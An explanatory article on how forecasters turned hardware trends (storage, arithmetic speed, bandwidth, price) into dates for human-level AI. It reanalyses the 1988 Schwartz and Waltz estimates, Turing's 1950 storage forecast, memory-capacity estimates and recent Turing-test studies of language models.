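# How the choice of hardware metric shaped historical AI timeline predictions

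## How a hardware trend is turned into a date for AI

A hardware-based AI timeline uses the growth of computer hardware to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The forecaster picks a metric that rises every year, such as memory or speed, estimates how much of it intelligence needs, and extends the trend until it reaches that amount. Such forecasts were common from the 1980s to the 2010s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and called this type "Moore's law hence AI".

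The date depends heavily on which measure of hardware the forecaster chooses. *Costs of human-level hardware*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, uses three measures to estimate the 2015 price of hardware equivalent to one human brain. Measured by data storage, the hardware cost $300 to $3,000, which a household could already afford. Measured by how fast a computer can follow the links of a large network, it cost $200 million to $7 billion, which only a government or a very large company could afford. Measured by arithmetic operations per second, it cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion, because estimates of how much arithmetic the brain does differed by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

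### The five parts and the formula

A forecaster first chooses a hardware metric, the unit in which to measure computers, and then sets a requirement in that unit. The requirement is usually a brain estimate, a figure for how much of the metric the human brain has or uses. The forecaster also needs a growth rate and a budget, since a state laboratory can afford a given machine long before a family can. These four inputs give a hardware date, the year in which a machine at the stated price meets the requirement. The forecaster then assumes how soon ability follows hardware to get a capability date, the year in which a machine does what the forecast names, such as matching human intelligence. Many forecasters never state this assumption and treat the two dates as the same.

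The hardware date is a matter of arithmetic:

hardware date = present year + doubling time × log₂(required amount / amount the budget buys today)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings. If the budget buys one eighth of the requirement today, three doublings close the gap, which takes six years at two years per doubling.

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, finds that $1,000 buys 10⁹, and expects that figure to double every 1.5 years. The gap is a factor of a million, or just under 20 doublings, so a $1,000 machine would match the brain estimate in 2030. The table shows how that date changes if the forecaster raises the requirement tenfold, slows the doubling time to 3 years, or raises the budget to $10 million.

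| Requirement (operations per second) | Doubling time | Date for $1,000 | Date for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 years | 2030 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years | 2035 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 years | 2060 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 years | 2070 | 2030 |

A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is five years at the faster pace and ten at the slower. The larger budget shortens the wait by 13.3 doublings, or 20 to 40 years. Halving the speed of growth doubles the wait, so it adds the most years when the target is far away. Together these inputs, none of them absurd, spread the date over sixty years.

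Because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the hardware requirement, forecasters can work with a rough estimate of that requirement. Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, had to convert an old estimate of the brain's computing power from instructions per second to arithmetic operations per second. She treated the two as roughly comparable because even a factor of ten amounts to about four years of progress.

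The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) calculates the date from a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. Its target was hardware that matches a brain's computing at the cost of a human worker, which AI Impacts put at $100 an hour, or about $2.6 million for a machine that lasts three years. The estimates ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future, both assuming growth of 16% a year, the slowest rate considered. At the fastest rate, 78% a year, the later estimate falls from 41 years to between ten and eleven.

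The choice of price trend can have the same effect. The researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used two price trends, one for ordinary retail computers and one for supercomputers, to estimate when $1 million would buy enough hardware to run a simulated brain. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, one trend gave 2019 to 2044 and the other gave 2042 to 2087.

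The example's range of 1.5 to 3 years is realistic for price-performance, which is the amount of a metric that a fixed sum buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, found that arithmetic speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors (GPUs) that machine learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each period. For the AI chips that customers bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI put the doubling time at 1.7 years. Most of that gain came in a spurt as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

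### What the metrics count

Storage is the amount of data a machine can hold, measured in bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, enough for one letter of English text. Disks hold more data than the memory next to the processor but deliver it more slowly, so a forecaster who has estimated the brain's capacity in bytes must still decide which kind of storage to price. The transistor count is the number of tiny electronic switches on a chip. Storage and transistor count both describe a machine's size without specifying its speed.

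Other metrics are rates. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is an older measure of processor speed. An instruction is one elementary command, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a number from memory. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does per second. (FLOP without the "per second" is a total, and is the usual unit for training compute, the operations that go into training one AI model.) Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can move to and from its memory each second. The interconnect, the set of links that carry data between processors, is also measured in data per second. Engineers introduced traversed edges per second, or TEPS, because arithmetic speed alone was not enough to judge how well a large computer moves data. The price of $200 million to $7 billion for a brain is based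 on TEPS.

A shortage of memory, which is an amount, has different consequences from a shortage of speed, which is a rate. A machine with a hundredth of the brain's speed could in principle run the same program, taking 100 days to do a day's thinking. A machine with too little memory cannot hold the whole program at once. It can fetch pieces from slower storage as needed, but in AI training this usually takes too long to be practical, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*.

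Rates also limit one another. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists its 2026 Rubin processor with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second and an arithmetic speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At those rates, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time unless a program does about 200 operations on each byte it fetches from memory. A forecaster who counts only operations therefore assumes that memory can supply data fast enough.

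Data sheets give peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The gap widens when many processors work together. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that ten processors of 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s together, because they lose time exchanging data. The $10 million column in the table above leaves out this loss and is calculated as if ten thousand times the money buys ten thousand times the useful speed.

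### Moore's law

The growth rate in these forecasts is often called Moore's law, whatever the metric, but the law itself is about the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described the trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but it also makes a faulty chip more likely. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

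Moore revised the rate in 1975 to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* explains that the newer data included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips do. So even for components, the rate depended on the type of chip. NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, on two pieces of silicon joined in one package. That is about five million times Moore's figure for 1975, or one doubling every 2.3 years since then.

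The number of components on a chip does not determine how fast they work, how quickly data reaches them or what the finished machine costs. Designers choose how to use the extra transistors, and other metrics can grow at different rates from the transistor count. In NVIDIA's comparison of its Hopper chip with the later Blackwell Ultra, the transistor count rose 2.6-fold. Compared with the H100, the best-known Hopper model, memory capacity rose 3.6-fold, memory bandwidth 2.4-fold and interconnect bandwidth twofold. Peak arithmetic speed rose 7.5-fold when 4-bit operations on the new chip are compared with 8-bit operations on the old one, but only 2.5-fold when both chips use 8-bit operations.

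These differences add up over longer periods. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic performance in NVIDIA's datacentre chips has doubled more than twice as often as memory bandwidth since the mid-2000s. Prices also change. Epoch AI calculated that an NVIDIA GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times more performance. A forecaster who needs a growth rate for bandwidth, or for any per-dollar metric, has to measure that rate directly.

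### The changing size of an operation

Comparing an old threshold with a modern chip is also difficult because an "operation" has no fixed size. A processor may need several instructions for one arithmetic operation, while a single instruction on an AI chip can trigger many arithmetic operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the matrix units that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, each of which did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. They count each step as two operations, while other analysts count it as one, so the reported speed of the same chip can differ by a factor of two.

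The length of the numbers matters far more. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data traffic, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Speed drops much more steeply at 64 bits, because AI has little use for such precision and chip designers have given 64-bit arithmetic few circuits. The table compares NVIDIA's figures for one Rubin chip with the 10¹⁶ operations per second of the invented example.

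| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Share of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 | 0.3% |
| 32-bit | 130 | 1.3% |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 40% |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 175% |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 350% |

The chip comfortably passes the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but falls short by a factor of 300 in 64-bit arithmetic, a gap the formula converts into 12 to 25 years. Its speed also depends on the type of number. For the same chip, Tom's Hardware lists 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit whole numbers, one seventieth of the rate for 8-bit numbers with a fractional part.

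To keep the trend consistent, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so that one 16-bit operation counts the same as two 8-bit ones. By that count, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025, so $1,000 bought a peak of roughly 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second. Neither method can show what a forecaster in 1985 meant by an operation. Where the original text leaves that unclear, it is fairer to give the hardware date as a range.

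### From hardware date to capability date

Even if the forecaster gets all of this right and the hardware is available on time, someone still has to know how to program it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which comes from steady work and money and is fairly predictable, from progress that needs new insights, which is not. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to a date for AI treats the whole problem as grind. That is legitimate only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often omitted this step.

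Hardware and software can also substitute for each other. AI Impacts defines human-level software as software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Better software could produce human-level AI on weaker machines, before the hardware date, while worse software would delay it, possibly by decades. Grace's conversion of an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows how long the delay can be. By her figures, a brain's worth of computing became cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009 and cost about $3 an hour by 2015. Grace observed that if hardware had been most of the problem, the robot revolution would already have begun.

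Some later forecasters also included algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in software that reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so the requirement in the formula shrinks each year while the hardware grows. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used this method and gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the measured rate was about 200%. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which shared most of Cotra's growth rates, gave 2043, or 2030 with measured rates.

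A dated forecast of this kind therefore needs two checks. The hardware date was right if a machine at the stated price reached the required level on the forecaster's own metric around the stated year. The capability date was right if a machine did what the forecast named around the year given for it. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. For example, with a doubling time of 1.5 years, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too high makes the hardware date five years late. If the forecaster also leaves out five years needed for software, the two errors cancel and the predicted year for AI is right by accident.

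## One brain measured in three units: the 1988 estimates of Schwartz and Waltz

Two essays in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*, make a good test case because they measure the same brain in different units. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, estimated the brain's bandwidth, memory and arithmetic speed. David Waltz was a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, maker of the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. He took Schwartz's figures for arithmetic and memory and calculated that $20 million would buy that much processing power in 2012 and that much memory in 2017. He gave no date for bandwidth, but the same method puts it between 1995 and 2001.

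### Three estimates from one count of neurons

Schwartz assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, though he allowed that it might have ten times as many. Neurons signal to each other with electrical spikes. As far as anyone knew, the brain made no use of a spike's exact size or shape, or of its timing within about two milliseconds, so he counted each spike as one bit. At about 100 bits per second from each neuron, the brain's internal bandwidth comes to 10¹³ bits per second.

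He estimated memory by counting synapses, the junctions where a neuron receives signals. A neuron can have 10,000 of them, which gives about 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. He judged that one byte was enough to record a synapse's long-term strength and that four more would cover its short-term chemical state. He put long-term memory at 10¹⁶ bytes and the short-term data at roughly the same.

The arithmetic estimate uses the same assumptions. A neuron combines 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes of synapse data 100 times a second, or 5 million bytes per second. Schwartz converted this, very roughly, into 10 million elementary operations per second. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

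Schwartz thought all these figures were uncertain by a factor of about 100. The last one also depends on copying the brain neuron by neuron. He said a rate many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if someone discovered what the neurons were computing. Moravec's estimate from the same year was only 10¹³.

### Waltz's two dates

Waltz set his budget at $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day. That would buy five Connection Machines at about $4 million each. He rated one machine at 3.6 × 10¹² bits per second on brain-like calculations, which made the five together four million times slower than the brain. He assumed that speed would grow a thousandfold per decade, the goal of a computing programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At that pace, speed doubles every year and grows four-million-fold in 22 years, which is 2009 counting from 1987.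 Waltz allowed about 25 years and gave 2012 as his estimate.

For memory, Waltz used 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, four times Schwartz's long-term figure. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million, so enough memory for a brain would have cost $20 trillion, a million times the $20 million budget. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, six more tenfold drops would bring the cost within budget in 30 years, by 2017.

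Memory comes later in this forecast even though it had less ground to make up. The table applies each growth rate to both shortfalls.

| Metric | Shortfall in 1987 | Date at a thousandfold per decade | Date at tenfold every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 4 million | 2009 | 2020 |
| Memory | 1 million | 2007 | 2017 |

If memory and processing grew at the same rate, memory would reach the brain's level two or three years before processing. The slower growth rate assumed for memory delays its date by ten years and puts it after processing, so the difference in growth rates accounts for more than the whole gap between Waltz's two dates.

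The memory rate also had better evidence behind it than the processing rate. Waltz took the memory rate from a 35-year price record, but the processing rate was a target set by DARPA. *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* reports that DARPA also helped pay for the first Connection Machine prototype. Elsewhere in his essay, Waltz argued that parallel processors should get cheaper as fast as memory does because they are mass-produced like memory chips. If so, processing belongs in the right-hand column and its date is 2020.

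The processing date also depends on Waltz's choice to compare bits per second instead of operations. His ratio implies 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bits per second for the brain, or about 72 bits for each of Schwartz's operations. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) lists 2.5 billion 32-bit additions per second for a full machine. If we compare operations instead, five machines fall short of the brain by a factor of 80 million, and the date moves from 2009 to 2013.

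### The missing factor of ten

Schwartz's memory figure is ten times what his own inputs give. At one byte each, 10¹⁵ synapses hold 10¹⁵ bytes, but he wrote 10¹⁶. This is not a misprint, since a page later he compares the brain with a one-gigabyte disk and gets a ratio of ten million, which requires the larger number. He may have had the higher neuron count in mind, which would give 10¹⁶ synapses, but his arithmetic estimate uses the lower one. Waltz's 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes equals four bytes at each of 10¹⁶ synapses, so Waltz's forecast probably includes the extra factor of ten too.

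At Waltz's rate of price decline, removing a factor of ten from the memory estimate moves the memory date five years earlier, from 2017 to 2012, the same year he gave for processing. Counting only the one byte of long-term strength for each of 10¹⁵ synapses gives 2009. These shifts are well within Schwartz's own margin of error, a factor of 100 either way, which puts the memory date anywhere from 2007 to 2027. The five-year gap between Waltz's two published dates is therefore too small to mean much.

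### A date from bandwidth

The Connection Machine's network, called the router, let any of its 65,536 processors send a message to any other. Thinking Machines measured 80 million 32-bit messages per second for random traffic and 250 million for regular patterns, or 2.6 to 8 billion bits per second. If five machines could be linked without losing communication speed, $20 million would buy 13 to 40 billion bits per second, which is 250 to 780 times less than Schwartz's estimate of 10¹³. If communication speed grew a thousandfold per decade, the gap would close between 1995 and 1997. If it grew at the same rate as memory, the gap would close between 1999 and 2001. Both rates are borrowed, since Waltz gave no trend for communication.

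These early dates depend on how one counts a spike. Schwartz counted each spike once, as it left the neuron, but it may then reach 10,000 synapses. On a machine that sends a separate message to each synapse, the requirement rises to 10¹⁷ bits per second. The dates then become 2008 to 2010 at the faster rate and 2019 to 2021 at the slower rate, about the same as the dates for processing.

W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, used bandwidth in another essay in the same issue and estimated that the machine was already fast enough. He based his estimate on what people can learn instead of on synapses. Experiments on memorising suggested that no more than a few bits per second enter long-term memory, and he estimated that an intelligent machine would need 10⁹ bits of storage, give or take a factor of 100. He guessed that it would have to access a large part of its knowledge several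 times a second. Allowing for inefficient storage, that required a memory bandwidth of about 10¹¹ bits per second, roughly what a Connection Machine had, which he said was not entirely a coincidence.

At Waltz's price, 10⁹ bits of memory cost about $60,000 in 1987. The two colleagues were considering the same machine, but their memory dates were therefore thirty years apart, because Waltz's estimate of the brain's memory was about 300 million times Hillis's. The unit hardly matters here, since they disagreed over whether to count everything the synapses could store or only what a person demonstrably remembers. Neither had evidence to settle the question. Hillis treated the synapse count as an upper bound because much of that capacity might be unused.

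### Why they counted processors and memory

The choice of units followed from the design of the machine. Hillis had worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, where a computer could take 15 minutes to recognise an object that an infant recognises in a fraction of a second. Neurons are about a thousand times slower than computer circuits, so he blamed the way engineers organised computers. *'Electronic Brain' Worthy of Name* (Garfinkel, 1990) reports his objection that most of the chips in an ordinary computer store numbers and do little of the calculating. He therefore gave each small block of memory its own simple processor. A bigger Connection Machine had more memory and more processors, and these were the quantities Waltz multiplied by five.

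Waltz also had a theory of intelligence that put memory at the center. Most AI programs of the time followed rules to search through possible solutions, but Waltz thought people more often recall a similar case they have met before. He and his colleague Craig Stanfill had built a medical diagnosis system that stored each past patient's record in a separate processor, compared all the records with a new patient's at once, and reused the diagnosis of the closest matches. The memory of such a system limits how much experience it can draw on, and the processors determine how quickly it can search that experience. A forecaster who accepts this theory would naturally ask how much it costs to store a lifetime of experience.

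The company's engineers did consider communication, and Stanfill's *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System* (1987) treated it as the main problem in designing a computer. But communication was harder to convert into a predicted date, because the router's speed varied threefold with the pattern of traffic and buyers could not look up a price per message as they could a price per megabyte.

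Thinking Machines also had a commercial interest in hardware forecasts. In Time's *Fast and Smart*, Hillis compared faster supercomputers to the engines that designers needed before they could build an aeroplane. But that interest does not explain the choice of metric, because Hillis's small estimate, under which the current model was nearly sufficient, was at least as good for sales as Waltz's large one.

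### What the hardware came to cost

US consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1987 and 2017, so Waltz's $20 million corresponds to about $40 million in 2012 and $43 million in 2017. HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation* gives the price of a gigaflop, a billion FLOP/s, as $640 in 2000 and $0.03 in late 2017. If the price fell at a steady rate between those dates, it was about $0.80 in 2012, when $40 million would have bought 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a twentieth of Schwartz's figure. By late 2017, $43 million bought 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which exceeds his figure. The processing date was therefore about five years too early, or somewhat more, because these are peak speeds and a working supercomputer costs more than its chips.

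DARPA's target was a fair guide to the price of arithmetic. The price of a gigaflop, which HumanProgress puts at $18.7 million in 1984, fell more than 400-fold per decade, closer to a thousandfold than to memory's hundredfold. Waltz's own requirement, counted in bits, was harder to meet. At the price Epoch AI calculated for AI chips at the end of 2025, 13 years after his date, the inflation-adjusted budget of about $57 million bought 8 × 10¹⁹ bit-operations per second, just over what he required.

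The forecast was less accurate for memory. Waltz needed 40 million gigabytes, so the price had to be near $1 a gigabyte in 2017. Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a computer owner's record of his purchases, lists 32 gigabytes for $330 in about 2017, or roughly $10 a gigabyte. At that price, the brain's memory would have cost over $400 million, nearly ten times the budget. By September 2025 he was paying $2.69 a gigabyte, which brings the total to $108 million, within a factor of two of the adjusted budget. Then demand surged, and by March 2026 the same memory cost $11.56 a gigabyte, more than in 2017. One person's retail purchases are weak evidence of market prices, but a tenfold error is too large to be explained by his choice of retailer.

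The cause was a slowdown in the decline of memory prices that began long after Waltz wrote. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of computer memory fell tenfold every 5.1 years from 1957 to 2018, very close to his rate. But from 2010 it fell only 15% a year, or tenfold in about 14 years. At that later rate, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the predicted date by about 14 years, instead of the five it would have added in 1988. If the memory requirement had been ten times smaller, the memory would have cost about $41 million in 2017, just within the adjusted budget. Waltz would then have predicted 2012 and been five years early, the same error as for processing.

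Waltz's starting point was less secure than the long fall in memory prices suggests. Flamm, in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, found that this twenty-year fall stopped abruptly in 1987, and that prices then rose for a sustained period for the first time in the industry's history. Waltz's assumed price of $500 a megabyte was also high. Motherboard's *The year that the entire computer industry ran out of memory* cites a low of $133 in October 1987. With that lower price, his method gives 2014, which would have made the forecast worse.

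In a footnote, Waltz said that disks would certainly be able to hold this much at an affordable price well before 2017, and he was right. The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* lists disk storage at $50,000 a gigabyte in 1987, $1 in 2004 and $0.10 in 2010. On those figures, 40 million gigabytes came within the budget between 2004 and 2006, and by late 2018 they cost about $1 million. Choosing disk over memory makes the date more than a decade earlier, but it ignores speed. The Connection Machine could exchange at most 320 megabytes per second with its disks. At that rate, reading 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes once takes four years, whereas in Schwartz's model the brain accesses every synapse 100 times a second.

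### The software would take longer

Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part of building human-level AI. He thought that understanding the mind, gathering its knowledge and engineering the software would probably take until well after 2017. The programmer Frederick Brooks had argued that adding people does not speed up a software project, and Waltz concluded that nobody could write a human-level system by hand, so it would have to learn much of its structure from experience. He thought that even with the right hardware and a suitable initial structure, the system might need the twenty years that a person takes to grow up, and that researchers would probably have to run the experiment more than once.

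A single twenty-year upbringing starting in 2017 would end in 2037, though Waltz did not give that year. This assumes that a machine learns at the pace of a child. He also expected machines to absorb encyclopedias and other texts quite readily, but he thought deep understanding would also require perception and knowledge of the physical and social world. Developers have since trained language models in months on far more text than anyone could read in twenty years. Waltz was right to separate the two dates, but his reason for a delay of decades depended on how machines would learn, which no hardware metric could have measured.

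## Forecasts from storage capacity and transistor counts

Before Waltz, the British mathematician Alan Turing had also used memory size to predict when machines would become intelligent. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) predicted that computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would be good at imitating people by about 2000. Later forecasters used other quantities, such as the number of transistors or artificial neurons. They were often right to within a few years about when hardware would reach the required size, but the abilities they expected did not arrive with it.

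### Turing's 10⁹ bits

Turing's prediction concerned the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and has to decide which is which. He expected that by the end of the twentieth century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing the test.

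Storage mattered to Turing because he described a digital computer as a machine that moves in steps from one definite state to another. He defined its storage capacity, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The Manchester computer, on which he ran programs, had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any other machine of this kind if it has the right program, enough storage and enough speed, so nobody would have to invent a new type of machine for thinking. The remaining questions were how much storage and speed the program needed and how to write it.

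In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end. He believed that people use only a very small part of this capacity for higher thinking and that most of it probably holds visual impressions. He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. His only support for this figure was a comparison with the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which he put at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

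Reaching 10⁹ bits did not require fast progress. Turing thought 10⁷ bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so capacity had to grow by a factor of 100 in fifty years, or double every seven and a half years. Even starting from the Manchester machine's 165,000 bits, doubling every four years was enough. Turing relied on his judgment that engineers would probably manage this, rather than extending a trend.

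Turing thought speed would probably need no improvement. Parts of a 1950 computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he counted this as a safety margin. The hard part was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people at that pace might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, so his calculation amounts to filling all 10⁹ bits by hand. The storage figure therefore measured the programmers' work as well as the machine's capacity. Turing wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it. Waltz made a similar suggestion 38 years later.

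The thousandfold margin was a weak reason to dismiss speed as a constraint, because billions of nerve cells work at the same time, while the computers of 1950 worked one step at a time.

### The imitation game after 2000

A year before Turing's date, the Microsoft researcher Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, compared the forecast with the computers of the day. He found the storage prediction astonishingly accurate and a little pessimistic, since a typical computer already had the capacity. Waltz's price trend gives a similar result, with the cost of 10⁹ bits of memory falling to $1,000 in 1996. The prediction about intelligence was too optimistic. Gray thought the chatbots of 1999 were a long way from passing Turing's test, and he expected a machine to pass within fifty years.

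Gray also argued against reading too much into such counts. He estimated that the brain stores no more than 10¹⁴ bytes and performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, only thirty times the speed of the largest computers then in existence. By that count supercomputers should have been close to human intelligence, and he joked that it would appear any day. He then did a similar count for the human genome, discarding the parts that do nothing or that everyone shares. That left about a million base pairs to make one person different from another, few enough to fit on a floppy disk, yet babies plainly differ by more than that. He concluded that both counts were missing something fundamental.

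Machines reached Turing's 70% figure about 25 years late. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they believed was human. The AI systems were three large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how it continues, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. In some games the language model was also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang.

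The five-minute results first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen later added 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator correctly picked the human. Turing had expected this share to be 70% or less.

| AI system | Time limit | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
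| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 83% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona far exceeded Turing's forecast, since interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama still met the forecast overall, but not among the undergraduates, who identified them correctly 72% to 74% of the time. However, Turing's threshold of 70% correct identifications is a low bar. ELIZA, which needs a tiny fraction of 10⁹ bits, missed it by only seven percentage points in the short games. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. The result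 therefore depends partly on what people expect of machines, which could not have been predicted from hardware trends.

2025 is not a sharp boundary either. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a bot, only 60% of guesses were right. This version is easier for the machine because the player has no human to compare it with. Jones and Bergen report that when other researchers tested older language models alongside a human, interrogators detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

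*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) cites these conflicting results as a reason for stricter tests, and notes that the models' lead shrank in the 15-minute games. Among people recruited online, for example, interrogators preferred Llama to the human in 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in Finnish, though only 36 people completed that experiment.

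The machines that succeeded were much bigger than Turing thought necessary. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program may be able to do the same. That much storage had been affordable for years. At the prices Gray gave in 1999, $10,000 to $100,000 per terabyte, it cost $8,000 to $80,000 on disk or tape. By 2017, even fast computer memory of that size cost about $8,000 at retail.

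Turing was much further off about speed. A model like Llama does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or roughly 800 billion, to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). A computer that did a million operations per second, faster than any in 1950, would need more than nine days for each token of a five-minute conversation. Training the model takes far more operations than running it.

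### What people remember and what synapses could hold

Turing guessed his figure of 10⁹ bits, but in 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, derived nearly the same number from experiments on learning and forgetting. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988).

Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. After a delay of minutes to days, the experimenters tested them, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions that someone with only a vague memory could still answer. In many of the experiments, a second group answered the same questions without having seen or heard the material, so Landauer could subtract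 correct guesses. He expressed the remainder in bits, with one bit for each true-or-false question answered correctly purely from memory, and divided it by the time spent learning. The result was close to two bits per second in every kind of experiment.

Two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits. People forget, so they hold less than this at any one time. Landauer's estimate was somewhat over 10⁹ bits, which Merkle considered accurate only to within a factor of ten. Hillis's figure of 10⁹ bits came from the same kind of evidence.

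Counts of synapses lead to 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, at least ten thousand times Landauer's estimate. Merkle, like Hillis, doubted that the brain uses all of this capacity. The two methods also measure different things. Landauer made this distinction in the title of his 1988 paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. His rate covers only what people can later show they have learned. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and whatever the brain needs to see a picture or understand a sentence. His figure therefore suits forecasts of machines that know as many facts as a person, but not forecasts of machines that copy the brain.

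The choice between these estimates moves the hardware date by decades. The table shows the year in which $1,000 would buy enough computer memory if Waltz's price trend continued. It also gives the 2015 cost of the same amount of disk storage, using AI Impacts' price of about $30 a terabyte. The last row is an early estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann, who counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime. Merkle thought that estimate was almost certainly too high.

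| Basis of the brain estimate | Bits | $1,000 of memory on Waltz's trend | Disk storage in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers | 10⁹ | 1996 | under 1 cent |
| Synapses, low count | 10¹³ | 2016 | $38 |
| Synapses, high count | 10¹⁵ | 2026 | $3,750 |
| All impulses in a lifetime | 10²⁰ | 2051 | $375 million |

Errors within one method change the predicted date much less. A 2024 paper in *Neuron* put the human brain's information flow at ten bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). If people kept all of it, they would store information at five times Landauer's rate, which would delay the date by only three and a half years.

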